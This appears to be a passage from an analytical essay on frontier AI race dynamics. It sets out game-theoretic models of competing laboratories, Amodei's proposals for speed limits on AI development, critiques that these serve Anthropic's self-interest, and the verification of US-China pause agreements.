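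Suppose, for example, that AGI would earn the winner 10, a disaster would cost every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 15% whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5. A firm that stays out while a rival builds it expects −15. Each firm therefore does better by racing if a rival would otherwise build AGI, although all of them would prefer that nobody built it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances.

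Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard rate, λ, is constant, two firms that are level with safety research earn more by keeping pace with it than by racing when

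λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves at half speed. The firms gain from slowing down only if racing carries a yearly risk above 10%. They would still race at a 5% risk, which would horrify everybody else, because they count only their own lost profits.

At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. At high risk, only pacing is stable. A firm that is ahead can lower the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up.

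Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Armstrong and colleagues' model favored secrecy, but information is more useful to firms that can respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper, reaches a similar conclusion about firms that are willing to stop only if their rivals do. It predicts that when these firms can't observe each other well, they will enter a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to stop first.

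Players in a simplified AI race behaved similarly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they based their choices on their opponent's last move and on who was ahead. They chose the unsafe option most when their own risk was low, but raising an already substantial risk made relatively little difference. A game is weak evidence about companies, which have boards and lawyers, but it suggests that a developer may be most reckless when it is behind.

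### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several laboratories in the scenario from the last section, where AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. Each laboratory chooses how much computing power to use for capability research and always devotes 5% to safety. Gan compares laboratories that race with laboratories that follow a common rule chosen to maximise their combined profits.

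| Who sets the pace | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three separate laboratories, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
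| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing laboratories hurry so much because each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but can remove only part of the danger by slowing down. On Gan's figures, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a laboratory because it is impatient, and another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the market. If one of three laboratories slows down, it removes only a third of the danger that all three could remove together. It therefore accepts another month's delay only if the same delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by

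3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

Under a common rule, nobody gains on anybody else and all the laboratories slow down together, so a reduction of 0.25% is enough.

How much of the risk rivalry for customers appears to explain depends on which change comes first. Removing the prize for speed first would lower the risk from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between full speed and the common rule. If the laboratories first had to count all the danger from their own research while still competing for the prize, the risk would fall to 33%, and rivalry would explain only 39% of the gap. The two estimates average 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

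These shares depend on the strength of the rivalry, which Gan chose so that three laboratories would spend 50% on research, the figure in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model shows that impatience alone would not make laboratories move that fast, but it doesn't measure how strongly real laboratories compete.

One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all laboratories. If one slows down slightly, its rivals in the main scenario don't change speed, and if it slows down a lot, they slow down by less than it does. Laboratories also respond to more effective safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of its benefit. If research reduced danger 25% faster, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed, but only to 66% with the extra racing.

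Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, promising four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, even if the audits make it somewhat safer.

In his model, publishing research would slow the race more. If every laboratory shared its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the pace that the common rule would set. But real laboratories publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals would also read the findings.

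### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wants governments to impose most of the slowdown on all developers at once. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI had begun to advance drastically faster since the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
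- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They need government support, since competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
- The United States and its allies seek an agreement with authoritarian countries, as far as they can verify it, and keep their controls on chip exports.

His November essay outlines legislation based on these ideas. According to Common Dreams, companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that failed independent tests. Companies would also have to let evaluators in and meet safety standards before advancing further. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so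 that states could go further.

The newest idea is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction under control.

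A fixed wait has a larger effect as AI development speeds up. If building each model takes four months, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the time between models, and a 60- to 90-day wait adds 50% to 75%. If AI reduced the building time to one month, the 14-day wait would add almost 50%, and the longer wait would triple or quadruple the time between models. However fast AI became, a series of models that each helped to build the next could grow by at most 26 models a year with the 14-day wait, and by at most four to six with the longer one.

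The delay could be much shorter in practice. While a new model waits, engineers can start on the next one with help from an older AI. Anthropic exempts safety research, which can also make models more capable. A company could also make larger improvements between models, which might be more dangerous than many small ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with much of the outline but doubts that officials could enforce it. He expects that a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without being honest. He also says developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

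### Can one company's example spread?

Amodei answers the objection about competition with what he calls a "race to the top". When new employees say they joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to explain that to the companies they turned down. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

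The promises to admit evaluators are some evidence for this, since OpenAI made its promise soon after Anthropic, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a developer than slowing down. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic leads the race to the top by racing towards superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

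### What restraint has cost Anthropic

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it publicly because it was too good at finding flaws in software. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, but he gives no figures.

Anthropic moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. According to Lotz, the delay did not follow a security incident, and Amodei called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is almost half of it.

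In the share prospectus it published in October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported the company's warning that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of an actual loss.

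Anthropic's business results show no obvious damage from delaying its model, but they are too early to rule it out. Its revenue in the three months to June was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, according to CNA's *Anthropic's soaring sales, steep losses put AI frenzy to IPO test* (2026). Its shares rose about 9% on the day of the November essay, Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The delay had barely begun by then, and any loss of customers would come once the model was late.

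Anthropic also continued to compete. A week after the September essay, it was considering a new model to counter GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). It released Fable 5.2 in November. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators unilaterally but would otherwise slow down only with the whole industry. He also finds that its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. The 14-day wait and the longer delay go a little beyond that position, but not far enough for Anthropic to lose its place among the leaders.

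### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings serve its own interests. Scientific American reported that an earlier call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, and that sceptics saw both the call and the announcement of Mythos as business strategy. On this view, calling a product almost too powerful to sell helps to advertise it.

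A more specific charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would use the rules to keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes him, notes that Google had released four new Gemini models since mid-October while Anthropic was holding back.

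The charge is more plausible for some of Amodei's proposals than for others. Audits and risk reports cost a small company a larger share of its income, so they could protect the existing leaders as a group. A waiting period mostly restrains whoever is ahead and gives others time to catch up, so it is a poor way to protect a lead. If fewer competitors make a race safer, as Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find in their race models, rules that keep newcomers out might lower the risk of disaster while raising prices and concentrating power.

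Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, whose bill would permanently ban superintelligence, argue that Amodei's plan is too weak. An American ban would address competition between American companies, but the United States would still need other countries to adopt one too.

### How large is America's lead?

Estimates of the American lead over China are fairly similar. The AI Futures Project uses four to eight months, and Epoch AI and ChinaTalk found six to seven. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. If all American developers matched Anthropic's six-week wait, they would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

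A leader that stops can stay ahead for longer than these figures suggest, because part of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from copying. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and relies more on its own slower research, so it needs 12 months to catch up. That is close to ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months for Chinese laboratories without a leader to follow. The 81% comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments about the lead and the time to catch up, so it isn't an independent measurement.

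In this model, the leader can also move very slowly and keep its lead permanently if it spends at least 0.86% of its computing power on capability research. The common rule that took 69 months allowed only 0.06%. American companies could therefore slow down greatly without Chinese cooperation, but China would overtake them if they moved at the slowest pace that would suit them as a group.

If the first country to finish can use its AI to end the danger in both countries, for example through defence, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the worldwide risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A pause by both lowers it to 27%, so the competitive objection seems to fail in this case, since the leader can achieve nearly all the reduction in risk without an agreement. If the first country can't end the danger in both, the follower goes on developing AI less safely. Even a two-year pause by both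 countries then leaves a risk of 79%, compared with 7% if the first country can end it.

National rules can also backfire. If the follower keeps racing, a monthly cap on risk like the one in the last section makes the leader's AI safer but raises the risk for the world. This is because the cap slows the leader most near the end of the race, when a follower that catches up has very capable AI. Gan finds that requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety spreads the delay more evenly over time.

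How much it matters to be overtaken depends on whether the new leader could stay ahead. RAND has modelled how a temporary technological lead could strengthen a country's economy until its rival can no longer compete. It warns that governments may overreact to leads that would soon disappear, or underestimate the conditions that make a lead last. Losing first place for six months would do little harm if the new leader's advantage would soon disappear, but might be irreversible if the conditions for a lasting lead were in place.

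Amodei's main answer to fears about China is to deny it advanced chips while American companies slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has an even larger margin than Amodei believes, and several ways to restrain China. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei on China and open-source AI all year. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips widely, and Anthropic has one in keeping them from its Chinese competitors.

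### What the two governments want

President Trump still puts winning first, but after he hosted Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the governments also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next due by November. At the end of November, Amodei still cited the hotline as the main step forward with China, which suggests the talks had not yet produced anything larger. A hotline could keep an accident from becoming a conflict, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

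American policy could soon change, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

China's government supports international rules while promoting rapid adoption at home. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. A month later the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027. Neither policy commits China to slowing its most advanced research.

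### Would an agreement hold?

The AI Futures Project believes that a long slowdown needs an international agreement. In its Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips, and companies train models only in data centres that inspectors have audited.

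Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* tests whether each country would keep such a promise. In his example the value of the outcome to either country is:

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| This country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| This country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without inspection, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection changes the choice, because a cheat who is caught in time gets only 1.0 when the other country restarts its own programme. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat. Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

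2.5 ≥ 3.2 − 2.2 × q

so inspectors need to catch only about 32% of cheats to make cheating unattractive. That may not reassure a government, since a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success.

The inspectors' task gets harder during a pause, because both countries keep adding chips. The follower could use them to catch up faster once it started cheating, leaving less time to discover it. Monitoring has to become more intensive, and countries will not pay more for it than the 1.5 they each gain from the agreement. Gan calculates how long the follower would need, and his formula gives the cost:

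| Months since the pause began | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The agreement becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, it lasts 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes it unsustainable from the start. All of these durations are well short of Plan A's five-year pause. An agreement is also harder to sustain between more equal countries. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

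Gan says no evidence supports the most important of these values, so the dates mean little. The direction of the effect is more believable, and it suggests negotiators should limit chip production as well as chip use. His calculation also leaves out the danger of letting a rival's inspectors see sensitive sites, which could make governments refuse even cheap monitoring.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge what researchers are doing with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible rule that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could check the data, but nobody can yet prove that a model has no abilities beyond those a test reveals.

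Countries can also leave an agreement openly. The United States withdrew in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). Leaving an AI pause with notice would do less harm than cheating, because the other country could restart at the same time.
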